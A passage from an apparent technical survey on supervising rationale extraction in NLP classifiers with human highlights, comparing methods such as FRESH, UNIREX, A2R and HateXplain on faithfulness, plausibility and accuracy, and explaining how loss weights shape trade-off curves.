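| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.476 (0.000) | 0.477 (0.331) | 0.344 (0.519) |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.903 (0.379) | 0.917 (0.692) | 0.733 (0.701) |

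In the joint model, adding human highlights raised agreement on four of the five datasets and never lowered the task score by more than 0.006. Training without highlights broke down on MultiRC and CoS-E, where the selector found none of the words humans had highlighted, yet the task scores were within about 0.01 of the full-input model's. The predictor probably answered from the wording of the questions and answer options. If accuracy barely depends on the rationale, it can't show whether human highlights make a worse rationale.

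The two supervised models agree with e-SNLI's highlights about equally well (0.692 and 0.701), but their task scores differ by 0.184, most likely because of how they were trained. The joint model's predictor learns from the selector's own choices, while the pipeline's predictor learns from human highlights and gets only imperfect predictions of those highlights at test time. The human highlights in e-SNLI also omit the premise of every neutral pair.

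### FRESH and its three separate losses

FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, uses one classifier to score the words and another to learn from the shortened texts. An extractor can also be trained between them to mark the highest-scoring words. Each of the three networks minimizes its own cross-entropy, so there is no weighted sum of losses and no α to set. Some of the extractor's training targets come from the first classifier's scores and others from human highlights, and the proportion of each controls how much the highlights count, as a loss weight would.

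Jain and colleagues tried this with human highlights for 0, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the training texts. The highlights improved the task score slightly on Evidence Inference, where the task is to decide from a clinical trial report how a treatment affected an outcome, and made no difference on MultiRC.

Without human highlights, FRESH's best variants came close to a full-text model on most datasets. Macro F1 was 0.94 against 0.95 on Movies with 30 percent of the words, 0.67 against 0.68 on MultiRC with 20 percent, and 0.68 against 0.73 on Evidence Inference with 10 percent. The largest loss was on SST, where 20 percent of the words gave 0.81 against 0.90. FRESH reached only 0.68 to 0.70 on SST when it used gradients instead of attention weights to score the words.

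### A length target as another weight

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, train both parts together and select whole sentences. An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps as little as possible about the input while still predicting the output. Here the bottleneck is the set of selected sentences. If θ is the selector's probability of choosing a sentence and π is the target share of sentences, the loss without highlights is

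−ln *q*(correct label | selected sentences) + β × Σ KL(θ, π)

where *q* is the predictor's probability, the sum runs over sentences, and

KL(θ, π) = θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

The KL term is zero when every sentence has probability π, which would be a useless selector. The label loss has to push some sentences up and let others fall. With π = 0.2, a sentence that the selector is certain to choose costs ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, and one that it is certain to omit costs ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. Moving a sentence from firmly out to firmly in therefore costs 1.39, or in general

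β × ln((1 − π)/π)

The penalty for selecting a sentence is 2.20 at π = 0.1 but only 0.41 at π = 0.4. Lowering π from 0.2 to 0.1 increases this penalty as much as raising β by 59 percent would, so π acts as a loss weight as well as a target length. This matters because, in an earlier draft, Paranjape and colleagues report little sensitivity to β and set it to 1. At test time, the model still takes the top π share of sentences.

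For texts with human highlights, they drop the KL term and use a highlight loss with weight γ, also set to 1:

−ln *q*(correct label | selected sentences) − γ × Σ *r* × ln θ

Here *r* is 1 for a highlighted sentence and 0 for any other. As printed, the formula omits the same half as UNIREX's plausibility loss, probably again as shorthand. If copied literally, it would also leave the selector with no length penalty, because the KL term is gone.

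The next table gives their task scores (weighted F1, in percent), with IOU F1 against human highlights in brackets. In the "highlights only" column, the predictor receives only the human highlights in training and testing. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Dataset | Full text | Highlights only | Selector, no highlights | Selector, highlights for 25% of texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
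| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 (45.5) | 88.8 (66.6) |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 (24.3) | 66.4 (54.4) |
| Movies | 91.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 (39.6) | 85.4 (43.4) |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 (16.5) | 63.4 (32.3) |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 (10.0) | 46.7 (13.3) |

Accuracy and agreement rose together on four datasets. On BoolQ, the task score fell by 1.8 points as agreement rose, but the results are reported without spreads, so it is unclear whether that drop is more than noise. Paranjape and colleagues conclude that highlights for a quarter of the texts are enough to close the gap with a model that reads the full text. This is roughly true on FEVER and MultiRC, but gaps of 2 to 6 points remain on the other three datasets.

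Paranjape and colleagues tuned their models using agreement with human highlights on the development set, so highlights also influenced the "no highlights" column. The comparison is therefore between using highlights only for tuning and using them for both tuning and training.

The "highlights only" scores are higher than the full-text scores on all five tasks, so human highlights contain enough evidence for these tasks. But the scores are a generous upper bound, because annotators knew the correct label when they marked the test texts, while a selector has to choose words without knowing it.

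### UNIREX's much larger losses

Against this background, the select-then-predict results from Chan and colleagues look alarming. They ran their own versions of FRESH and A2R, a jointly trained model that Mo Yu and colleagues published in 2021. A2R has an additional predictor that sees the full text through attention weights, to steady the training of the predictor that sees only the selected words. Chan and colleagues added highlight supervision to both models and called the supervised versions FRESH+P and A2R+P. Task scores are in percent, with spreads over three seeds.

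| Dataset | Full input | FRESH | FRESH+P | A2R | A2R+P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 94.86 | 78.78 ± 6.48 | 78.95 ± 5.18 | 79.39 ± 11.67 | 81.26 ± 0.52 |
| Movies | 95.83 | 94.00 ± 1.44 | 74.84 ± 12.22 | 79.78 ± 7.14 | 73.22 ± 0.75 |
| CoS-E | 64.13 | 24.81 ± 3.46 | 20.36 ± 0.66 | 21.77 ± 1.31 | 20.91 ± 0.48 |
| MultiRC | 69.91 | 64.47 ± 3.41 | 38.41 ± 5.34 | 36.39 ± 0.00 | 41.42 ± 8.73 |
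| e-SNLI | 90.80 | 72.92 ± 8.71 | 73.44 ± 12.88 | 52.72 ± 14.08 | about 77.7 |

The last cell is reconstructed from Chan and colleagues' normalized score for that model, which implies 77.7. They print 77.31 ± 0.72 there, but this is identical to the model's token F1 and looks like a copying error.

The full-input column reports results for their two-network model trained for plausibility but not faithfulness. Its agreement scores match those of FRESH+P to the last digit on all five datasets, so the two almost certainly share the same extractors. The fall from 94.86 to 78.95 on SST therefore comes from hiding the unselected words from the predictor. Choosing words by human highlights, which is the change from FRESH to FRESH+P, adds 0.17 points on SST.

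In the original FRESH paper, hiding text from an SST predictor also lowered its performance, by 9 points with attention scores and at least 20 with gradients. Chan and colleagues used integrated gradients, so their loss of about 16 points isn't surprising. A predictor that sees a fifth of a 19-word snippet gets about four words, and dropping a single "not" can reverse the sentiment.

CoS-E and MultiRC need a different explanation because the models hardly work on them. CoS-E has five answers per question, so random guessing scores 20 percent, and FRESH+P scores 20.36. On MultiRC, about 57 percent of the test answers have the same label. A model that always predicts that label gets an F1 of 73 percent on it and 0 on the other, which averages to 36 percent. A2R scores 36.39 with no spread, so it must have given the same prediction for every text. FRESH+P scores two points higher than A2R.

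These scores can't be a fair measure of how well human highlights suit the task. When Paranjape and colleagues gave a predictor only human highlights, it scored 76.6 on MultiRC, ten points better than their full-text model. FRESH+P's extractor imitates the highlights well, with a token F1 of 0.78, so a working predictor should have done far better than constant guessing.

The most likely cause is a difference in how the papers treat the question. Jain and colleagues select words only from the passage and always give the predictor the question and candidate answer. Paranjape and colleagues also leave the question unmasked. Chan and colleagues mention no such exception. If their selector chose from the whole input, an extractor trained on highlights would give the question and answer low scores, since MultiRC's annotators marked sentences in the passage. The predictor would then receive evidence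 without the answer it has to judge. Integrated gradients can keep words from the answer, which would explain why FRESH without highlights still reached 64.47. On CoS-E, dropping the answer would make the inputs for the five options nearly identical, leaving the predictor little basis for choosing between them.

Rationale length may also have contributed. Chan and colleagues say that all their results are averages over three seeds and five lengths, from 1 to 50 percent of the tokens. If that includes the task scores of FRESH and A2R, some predictors received only one word of an SST snippet or a CoS-E question. Jain and colleagues set the length to that of the average human highlight, rounded to the nearest ten percent, or to 20 percent where they had no highlights.

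Neither explanation fits Movies well. FRESH scored 94.00 there, the same as in the original paper, and adding highlights lowered the score by 19 points. But the FRESH+P runs vary by 12 points, and Paranjape and colleagues' predictor scored 97.0 on human highlights alone. Their highlights were whole sentences, while FRESH+P's predictor sees separate words and was trained on only about 1,600 reviews. Unstable training seems more likely than a real conflict, though these results aren't enough to be sure.

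Training on human highlights may also make the results of joint training more stable. Adding highlights to A2R (A2R+P) reduced the spread in results from 11.67 to 0.52 on SST and from 7.14 to 0.75 on Movies. The highlights give the selector a fixed target, so it depends less on noisy signals from a half-trained predictor. The spread grew on MultiRC, but A2R had been giving the same answer to every example there.

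The deletion scores alone would have hidden most of these failures. On MultiRC, FRESH+P has perfect sufficiency and close to the best agreement with human highlights of any method Chan and colleagues tested. Its comprehensiveness is 0.000, as expected for a predictor whose output hardly depends on its input. On the three datasets where FRESH+P clearly beats guessing, its comprehensiveness is 0.143 to 0.193, compared with 0.283 to 0.335 for the two-network model trained for both faithfulness and plausibility. The change from FRESH to FRESH+P is within the spreads on all three.

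All of these models are several years old. Kamp and colleagues' results for ModernBERT suggest that newer models may lose less performance when given only highlights.

### Passing the label through the choice of words

High accuracy from a few selected words doesn't prove that those words contain the evidence. The selector receives the whole text, so in joint training it could learn to select commas from positive reviews and full stops from negative ones. The predictor would learn that a comma means "positive". The rationale for the film review would then be a few commas, even though the label would be correct.

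This rationale would pass both deletion tests. Sufficiency is zero, as always. Removing the commas leaves the full stop, which makes the predictor switch to "negative", so comprehensiveness is high. The rationale is also faithful to the predictor, which did use the commas. But the decision took place in the selector, which the rationale doesn't explain.

When the label loss trains the selector, as in the 2016 model, A2R and the information-bottleneck model, the selector can learn to signal the label through its choice of words. Selecting whole sentences prevents it from using a lone comma as the signal, but the choice of sentence can still carry one. In FRESH, the predictor's loss never reaches the extractor, so the two can't jointly learn such a code.

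FRESH still has a milder leak, because its word scores come from a classifier that has already processed the full review. If the classifier leans towards "positive", its top words are likely to include "superb" and "warm" and leave out "drags". The second classifier then gets one-sided evidence and repeats the first one's prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily explain why their method selected a particular rationale.

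Highlight supervision helps prevent arbitrary codes. On SST or Movies, a large enough highlight loss deters the selector from choosing commas, because annotators mark words and phrases. On MultiRC they mark whole sentences, so a comma inside a highlighted sentence counts as a correct choice, and a selector limited to a few words could use commas without penalty. Partial supervision also protects less well, because when only 25 percent of the texts have highlights, the other 75 percent train the selector on the label loss alone.

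Training on human highlights makes a selector pick readable words instead of signaling the label with commas, but the selector may still decide the label itself and reveal it through the words it picks. Highlights can make this milder leak worse, because annotators mark evidence for a label they already know. To imitate them on a review with both praise and criticism, the selector has to estimate the label and then pick the words that support it. The extreme case is e-SNLI's neutral pairs, where annotators highlighted words only in the hypothesis, so the lack of highlighted premise words reveals the label.

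One way to check for a private code between the selector and predictor is to replace the predictor with a person, who can't know the code. Jain and colleagues showed crowd workers rationales from 100 test texts per dataset, with three workers for each, and asked for the label. On Movies, the workers were right for 92 percent of FRESH's unbroken spans and 87 percent of its scattered words, compared with 99 percent for human highlights. They were also right for 84 percent of random spans, because many parts of a film review reveal its verdict. On MultiRC, they were right for 69 percent of FRESH's spans and 65 percent of random spans, a difference well within the sampling error for 100 texts. FRESH's predictors scored about as well as the workers on both datasets, so these results give no evidence of a private code. But the rationales came from FRESH without human highlights, the design least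 likely to have such a code.

The check would also miss a selector that picks readable but one-sided words. One could detect this by giving the predictor only the words that best support the *wrong* label, such as "plot drags in the middle" from the film review. If the predictor then chooses the wrong label for most texts, including those with much weaker evidence for it than this review has, the selector is deciding the label.

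## Supervising attention or attributions instead of a separate extractor

A separate extractor can imitate annotators without learning anything about the task model, and Jacovi and Goldberg see the same risk in components that learn to write explanations from human examples. Another approach does without the extra network. It takes word scores from the task model itself, either its attention weights or the output of an attribution method, and adds a loss that pulls them towards the highlights. The scores can then change only if the task model changes. (Resck and colleagues also train only the classifier, but their contrastive loss acts on its predictions instead of its word scores.)

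Suppose the film-review model relies on "harbour" and gives it an attention weight of 0.30, while "superb" gets 0.05. An attention loss would lower the 0.30, so the vector at "harbour" would contribute less to the prediction. But the model may still use the word, because a Transformer's vector at "superb" can include information about "harbour". The last layer could attend only to highlighted words and still base its prediction on "harbour".

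This is harder to do with attribution scores, because they measure how the output responds to each input word. If the output still depends on "harbour", a good attribution method should still give it a high score. The drawback is extra computation, because a gradient-based score is itself a gradient, which training has to differentiate again.

### The attention loss in HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) supervised attention on about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, on average between five and six words per post.

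Attention weights sum to 1 over a text, so the highlights need converting before the two can be compared. Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' marks for each word, divide by a temperature τ, and apply a softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. If *t* is a word's target and *a* is the model's attention weight, then

attention loss = −Σ *t* × ln(*a*)

total loss = task loss + λ × attention loss

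Suppose all the annotators had marked the same four words of the 25-word film review. With τ = 1, the target is 0.085 for each highlighted word and 0.031 for every other word, so the four highlighted words get only 34 percent of the attention. With τ = 0.2, they get 97 percent. Mathew and colleagues tuned τ on held-out data.

Normal posts have no highlights, so their target is equal attention to every word. To match this target, the model must first determine whether a post is normal, and its attention pattern then reveals the label. Select-then-predict models can leak the label in a similar way through the words they select.

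Mathew and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0.001 to 100 and chose 100, which gave the best task performance. It was the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have done better. With λ = 100 and τ = 0.2, spreading attention evenly over the film review would add 163 to the loss compared with matching the target exactly. A three-way classifier that gives every label the same probability has a task loss of 1.1. The task loss can therefore have little influence on the supervised attention until that attention is close to its target.

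### What moved, and in which direction

They trained two kinds of model, each with and without the attention loss. One was a BiRNN, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. The other was BERT, where they supervised the last layer's attention from the position whose vector the classifier uses. The table gives each result without supervision, then with it. Faithfulness is measured on the top five words only, not averaged over several lengths, so it isn't comparable with the UNIREX figures.

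| Model | Words scored by | Accuracy | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiRNN | Attention | 62.1% → 62.9% | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| BiRNN | LIME | same | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 69.0% → 69.8% | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
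| BERT | LIME | same | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 points in both models. The test set has about 1,900 posts, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, and Mathew and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between runs. The safest conclusion is that supervision did not reduce accuracy.

For the BiRNN's attention scores, agreement with human highlights rose a lot, comprehensiveness stayed the same and sufficiency got slightly worse. For BERT's attention scores, all three got worse, including agreement, which the extra loss was supposed to improve. Mathew and colleagues don't explain this. They supervised 1, 6 or 12 of the last layer's 12 attention heads, depending on the run, so the reported scores may include unsupervised heads. There could also be an error in the evaluation.

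The LIME rows are more informative about the model's behaviour, because LIME's scores don't come from the attention weights that the loss trained. In the BiRNN, supervision raised AUPRC by 0.198 when attention scored the words but by only 0.035 when LIME did. The attention weights became much more like human highlights, but the words that affected the prediction changed little. The BiRNN's attention layer has its own parameters and can partly act as a separate extractor, so it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

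In BERT, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.436 to 0.500 while its agreement with the highlights fell slightly. Supervision seems to have made BERT depend more on a few words, though not more on the ones people marked. Each result comes from a single run, so these changes could also be noise.

Mathew and colleagues also report that increasing λ improved task performance, agreement and sufficiency but worsened comprehensiveness. This doesn't fit BERT's results in the table, where the model with λ = 100 has lower agreement and worse sufficiency than the unsupervised one. One possible explanation is that small values of λ do even more harm than large ones. Or Mathew and colleagues may have read a higher sufficiency score as an improvement, since the score went up in both models when attention scored the words.

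Supervision also reduced bias in most comparisons, a benefit that the three goals don't cover. Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless posts just because they mention a frequently abused group. Mathew and colleagues measured this bias in three ways and report that supervision improved all three measures, but their table shows improvements in only five of six comparisons. The exception is the BiRNN's score for telling normal posts that mention a community from toxic posts that don't, which fell from 0.662 to 0.636. BERT's score on the same measure rose from 0.709 to 0.745.

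### Doubts about the labels

Later researchers have continued to train attention on this dataset. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that its model's predictions differed from the dataset's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts (31.1 percent). Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, which is 17 percent of the whole test set. They did not review the other posts, so they would have missed any problematic labels that the model also predicted.

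Some of the problematic posts were labeled "normal" but contained derogatory language about a group. Under the HateXplain loss, such a post trains the model to attend no more to the insult than to any other word. Wrong labels therefore distort the attention targets as well as the task loss, and an accuracy gain of 0.8 points is small compared with this much uncertainty about the labels. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), which trains a recurrent network on the same posts, has the same problem because it also averages the annotators' highlights into a single attention target.

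### Highlights added to integrated gradients

Chan and colleagues supervised attribution scores instead of attention. They added the plausibility loss to the faithfulness-only UNIREX model with integrated gradients (AA-F) to get AA-FP. They also added it to SGT, a 2021 method that trains the task model with a sufficiency loss so that integrated gradients explain it better, to get SGT+P. Each cell gives the score without the plausibility loss, then with it.

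| Dataset | AUPRC, AA-F → AA-FP | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC, SGT → SGT+P | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.481 → 0.476 | 0.292 → 0.296 | 0.171 → 0.185 | 0.514 → 0.504 | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.113 → 0.137 |
| Movies | 0.091 → 0.085 | 0.505 → 0.428 | 0.122 → 0.195 | 0.101 → 0.092 | 0.124 → 0.152 | 0.071 → 0.022 |
| CoS-E | 0.470 → 0.452 | 0.297 → 0.395 | 0.286 → 0.381 | 0.437 → 0.413 | 0.197 → 0.201 | 0.324 → 0.328 |
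| MultiRC | 0.188 → 0.191 | 0.505 → 0.545 | −0.071 → −0.077 | 0.186 → 0.186 | 0.214 → 0.280 | 0.033 → about 0.00 |
| e-SNLI | 0.453 → 0.448 | 0.330 → 0.341 | 0.383 → 0.406 | 0.425 → 0.430 | 0.288 → 0.286 | 0.361 → 0.339 |

The sufficiency value for SGT+P on MultiRC is reconstructed. Chan and colleagues report 0.283, but their normalized faithfulness score for that model implies a value of about zero.

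The plausibility loss failed to improve plausibility. AUPRC never changed by more than 0.024, and it fell more often than it rose. No change in comprehensiveness or sufficiency exceeded 1.4 times its standard error, and task scores changed by less than two points.

Chan and colleagues explain this by saying that attribution methods have no trainable parameters, while imitating human highlights takes a lot of capacity. One of their experiments on SST supports this explanation. Integrated gradients score every dimension of a word's vector, and UNIREX normally adds these scores to get one per word. When a small trainable network combined the scores instead, AUPRC rose from 0.476 to 0.548, with almost no change in faithfulness or accuracy. But this is still far below the two-network model's 0.858, and adding a trained network to combine the scores already brings the method closer to using a separate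 extractor.

The explanation is incomplete because the scores depend on the task model, which has plenty of parameters to train. Chan and colleagues gave the plausibility loss a weight of at most 1.0, compared with 100 in HateXplain. They also approximated integrated gradients with only three steps, so the loss was applied to a rough version of the scores. A third possibility is that the task and faithfulness losses counteracted the plausibility loss, which would mean the goals conflict. Runs with a much larger weight and more steps could help distinguish these explanations.

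AA-F and AA-FP use the same extractor, so comparing them avoids the main confound in the UNIREX results. But AA-FP's agreement with human highlights didn't rise, so the comparison can't show what is lost when agreement does rise. On MultiRC, the two-network model's comprehensiveness was only 0.135, while AA-FP, which also had a plausibility loss, reached 0.545. Including that loss in the objective therefore isn't enough to lower comprehensiveness, which falls when the extractor actually selects the words people marked.

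People also found the attribution-based rationales less convincing. On 50 SST texts, five annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well each rationale fitted the model's prediction. AA-FP averaged 3.26 and SGT+P 3.64, against 3.96 for the two-network model and 4.00 for human highlights.

### A selector trained on forced-labour news

By contrast, Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Towards Explainable Multi-Label Text Classification*, used the highlights to train a separate selector. Their 2,800 news articles are labelled for eleven indicators of forced labour, such as debt bondage and withheld wages, and one article can have several. The selector chooses a different set of words for each indicator, and the predictor uses those words to decide whether the indicator applies. They trained the selector and predictor together with reinforcement learning, as Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola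 did in 2016, and they tried this with and without a loss for matching the highlights.

They repeated this with seven pretrained Transformers. The table gives the best model, XLNet, and the mean over all seven. Agreement is measured by IOU F1. Sufficiency is on the reversed scale, so higher is better.

| Model | Weighted F1 | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (reversed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
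| XLNet | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| Mean of seven | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.93 → 0.92 |

Highlights improved task performance with every Transformer and didn't lower comprehensiveness with any. Mendez Guzman and colleagues summarize the XLNet gains as 10, 15 and 4 percent. The first two are relative gains, but the last is in points and would be about 12 percent as a relative gain.

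These results are encouraging, but an agreement of 0.22 is still low, so we can't conclude much from them about a model that imitates people well. The selector's rationales were on average 37 percent shorter than the human ones. Agreement and comprehensiveness also didn't rise together across the indicators. For XLNet trained with highlights, "excessive overtime" had the highest comprehensiveness (0.63) but an agreement of only 0.16, while "abusive working and living conditions" had a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and an agreement of 0.30.

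The sufficiency scores are odd, because a select-then-predict model should score exactly 1 on this scale. Mendez Guzman and colleagues presumably ran the predictor on whole articles for comparison, though it was never trained on them. This may also affect their comprehensiveness scores.

### Do faithful attribution methods also agree with people?

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, looked for the conflict without training on highlights. They applied six attribution methods to ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for sentiment, user requests and news topics. They used word rankings from GPT-4 in place of human highlights, after checking on a sample that the rankings correlated well with one researcher's (0.71 to 0.86).

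LIME and Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, were generally the most faithful methods. They also overlapped most with GPT-4's choices, and Lu and Ma conclude that the two goals can be complementary. GPT-4's rankings were surprisingly faithful too. On news topics with BERT, their comprehensiveness was 0.585, compared with 0.887 for Shapley values, 0.688 for LIME and 0.216 for integrated gradients. GPT-4 ranked the words without access to the classifier's internals, yet its rankings explained the classifier better than some methods that use its gradients.

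The evidence on agreement is weaker than it looks. Lu and Ma report that the top four words from LIME and Shapley values overlapped with GPT-4's top four by more than 60 percent on sentiment and user requests. But most of these texts are very short, averaging about seven to nine words, and two random choices of four words from a seven-word text overlap by 57 percent on average. Correlations over the full rankings were weak. LIME and Shapley values also work by removing words, which favours them on deletion tests.

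Like the ERASER baselines, this comparison can't show how much training for agreement would reduce accuracy or faithfulness. A good method can be both faithful and plausible if the model already relies on sensible words, and training for agreement matters most when the model doesn't.

### A comparison from written explanations

The same question applies to models that write their explanations in sentences. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, as graded by GPT-4o, in a small sample of models. Larger models gave better explanations, so general ability may account for the correlation.

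*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained four small image-and-text models to decide whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". The models were trained on explanations written by larger models, not by people. One kind of quality improved while another declined. The share of explanations that the image supported rose from 61.5 to 79.3 percent on average, and accuracy was about the same as after training on labels alone.

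They also ran a test similar to comprehensiveness. They used an image editor to weaken the evidence an explanation cited, then checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. On average, the untrained models passed most often. Training on explanations lowered the average pass rate, markedly for LLaVA, one of the four models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' explanations list many visual details, including unimportant ones, and that the small models learn to cite details that don't affect their decisions. This can't fully account for the decline, because models trained only with a reward for correct answers also passed less often than the untrained ones.

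## Setting the loss weights and tracing the trade-off curve

Most of the results so far come from one setting of the loss weights, usually the best of a few that the researchers tried. Other weights might have given closer agreement with human highlights and lower comprehensiveness, or the reverse. Measuring the trade-off requires training the same model with many settings of the weights and plotting its scores against each other.

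### What a weighted sum can reach

Suppose a model is trained to minimize w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂, where L₁ is a task loss and L₂ is a plausibility loss. Only the ratio of the weights affects which model has the lowest total, so the weights can always be scaled to sum to 1. The worked example of UNIREX's joint loss used weights of 1 for the task loss and 0.5 for each of the other three losses, which is equivalent to 0.4 for the task loss and 0.2 for each of the others.

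If both weights are positive, the model with the lowest weighted total loss is Pareto-optimal, because any model that was at least as good on both losses and better on one would have a lower total.

The converse doesn't hold, because some Pareto-optimal models never have the lowest total. Suppose that only three models are available:

| Model | Task loss | Plausibility loss | Total with weights 0.64 and 0.36 |
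| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Model C is Pareto-optimal, since A has a worse plausibility loss and B has a worse task loss. With the weights in the table, A and B tie, and C has a higher weighted loss than either. More weight on the task loss favours A and less favours B, so no choice of weights gives C the lowest weighted loss. On a plot of the two losses, C lies above the straight line from A to B, where the trade-off curve is not convex. Someone who raised w₂ in small steps would see training jump from A to B and might conclude that no models lie between them.

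Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023) state in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* that in a convex problem, each Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some choice of weights. In other problems, no choice of weights reaches the solutions where the trade-off curve bends inward. Training a whole Transformer is not a convex problem. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), which compares ways to train one network on several tasks, suggests that this limit may matter less for networks with many more parameters than they need, but leaves the question for future work.

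Putting a ceiling on one loss avoids the problem. Minimizing the task loss among models with a plausibility loss of at most 0.70 would select C. Raimundo and colleagues note that such constraints make each optimization harder. For a neural network, one could approximate the ceiling by penalizing only the part of the plausibility loss above 0.70, much as UNIREX's margins exclude part of the faithfulness losses.

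### Why equal weights don't mean equal influence

The size of a loss is a poor guide to its influence on training, because parameter updates depend on gradients. In the worked example of UNIREX's joint loss on the film review, the comprehensiveness loss contributed 0.028 of the 0.345 total, or 8 percent, but had the largest effect on the task model's outputs.

For each version of the review, the log-odds of "positive" are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of "positive". If a version's cross-entropy has coefficient *c* in the total loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to that version's log-odds has size |*c*| × (1 − *p*).

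| Version of the review | *p* | Coefficient of its cross-entropy | Size of the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 0.90 | 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 0.10 |
| Without the rationale | 0.35 | −0.5 | 0.325 |
| Rationale alone | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The comprehensiveness loss therefore pushes down the prediction without the rationale more than three times as hard as the total loss pushes up the prediction on the full text. Once the comprehensiveness difference reaches its margin, that push drops to zero. The sufficiency loss, by contrast, contributed 0.109, but nearly half of that was the constant margin, which has no gradient.

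Recording the size of each weighted loss's gradient on the shared parameters every few hundred steps is a better check on the weights than comparing the losses' contributions to the total. Adjusting the weights until those contributions are similar would be a mistake. If the plausibility gradient is a hundredth the size of the others throughout training, a plausibility weight of 1 is effectively close to zero.

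### The contrastive rationale loss

Resck and colleagues traced trade-off curves with two losses, the ordinary task loss and one they call the contrastive rationale loss. For each training text, they give the classifier the highlighted words alone and also a few random selections of words from the same text. Let *s*ₕ be the classifier's raw score for the correct label on the highlighted words, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be its raw scores for that label on two random selections. Then

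contrastive loss = −ln [ exp(*s*ₕ) / (exp(*s*ₕ) + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)) ]

Suppose the score for "positive" is 2.0 on "superb warm funny moving", 0.5 on one random selection and 0 on the other. The fraction is 7.39 / 10.04 = 0.74, and the loss is 0.31. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be ln 3 = 1.10. Training lowers the loss by making highlighted words count more towards the correct label than other words from the same text.

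The loss never compares the "positive" score with the "negative" score. Adding 5 to the "positive" score of every selection would leave the loss unchanged, but the classifier might then label every review positive. This explains why the models trained without a task loss did so badly that Resck and colleagues left them off their main plots.

It resembles a sufficiency loss for human highlights, since it raises the score on the highlighted words alone. It has no counterpart to the comprehensiveness loss, because the classifier never sees the text with the highlights removed. Sufficiency should therefore benefit more than comprehensiveness.

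The total loss is w₁ × task loss + w₂ × contrastive loss, with weights that sum to 1. Resck and colleagues freeze the Transformer and train only the final classification layer on its output vectors, which amounts to logistic regression. Both losses are convex in that layer's parameters, so training finds the global minimum for any weights, and varying the weights can reach every point on the trade-off curve between the two training losses. Training also takes little compute, because each text goes through the Transformer once and all the classifiers use the stored vectors. The drawback is that highlights can change only how the final layer uses those vectors, not how the Transformer represents a text.

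### Choosing the next weights with NISE

Evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced models, with many nearly identical ones in one region and a large gap elsewhere. Resck and colleagues choose weights with NISE (Non-Inferior Set Estimation), a procedure from the 1970s that uses the models already trained to decide which weights to try next. With two losses, it works like this:

1. Train one model on each loss alone.
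2. For two neighbouring models on the curve, find the weights that give them the same total.
3. Train a new model with those weights. If its total is lower, it is a new point between the two.
4. Repeat for whichever pair of neighbours leaves the most room for an undiscovered model between them, until the remaining gaps are small enough.

Let the two starting models be A and B from before, with losses of (0.20, 1.00) and (0.60, 0.30). Equal totals require

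0.20 w₁ + 1.00 w₂ = 0.60 w₁ + 0.30 w₂

so 0.40 w₁ = 0.70 w₂. With weights that sum to 1, w₁ = 0.70 / 1.10 = 0.64 and w₂ = 0.36. On the plot, these weights tilt the search at right angles to the line from A to B, which is the direction in which a better model would lie.

Suppose the new model, D, has a task loss of 0.35 and a plausibility loss of 0.50. Its weighted total is 0.40, compared with 0.49 for A and B, so it belongs on the curve. This leaves two gaps, one between A and D and one between D and B. No model can have a task loss below A's 0.20, a plausibility loss below B's 0.30, or a lower total than D under the weights used to train D. A model not yet found could therefore lie at most 0.068 below the line from A to D and at most 0.085 below the line from D to B. NISE explores the gap between D and B next because its bound is larger, using weights of 0.44 for task loss and 0.56 for plausibility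 loss.

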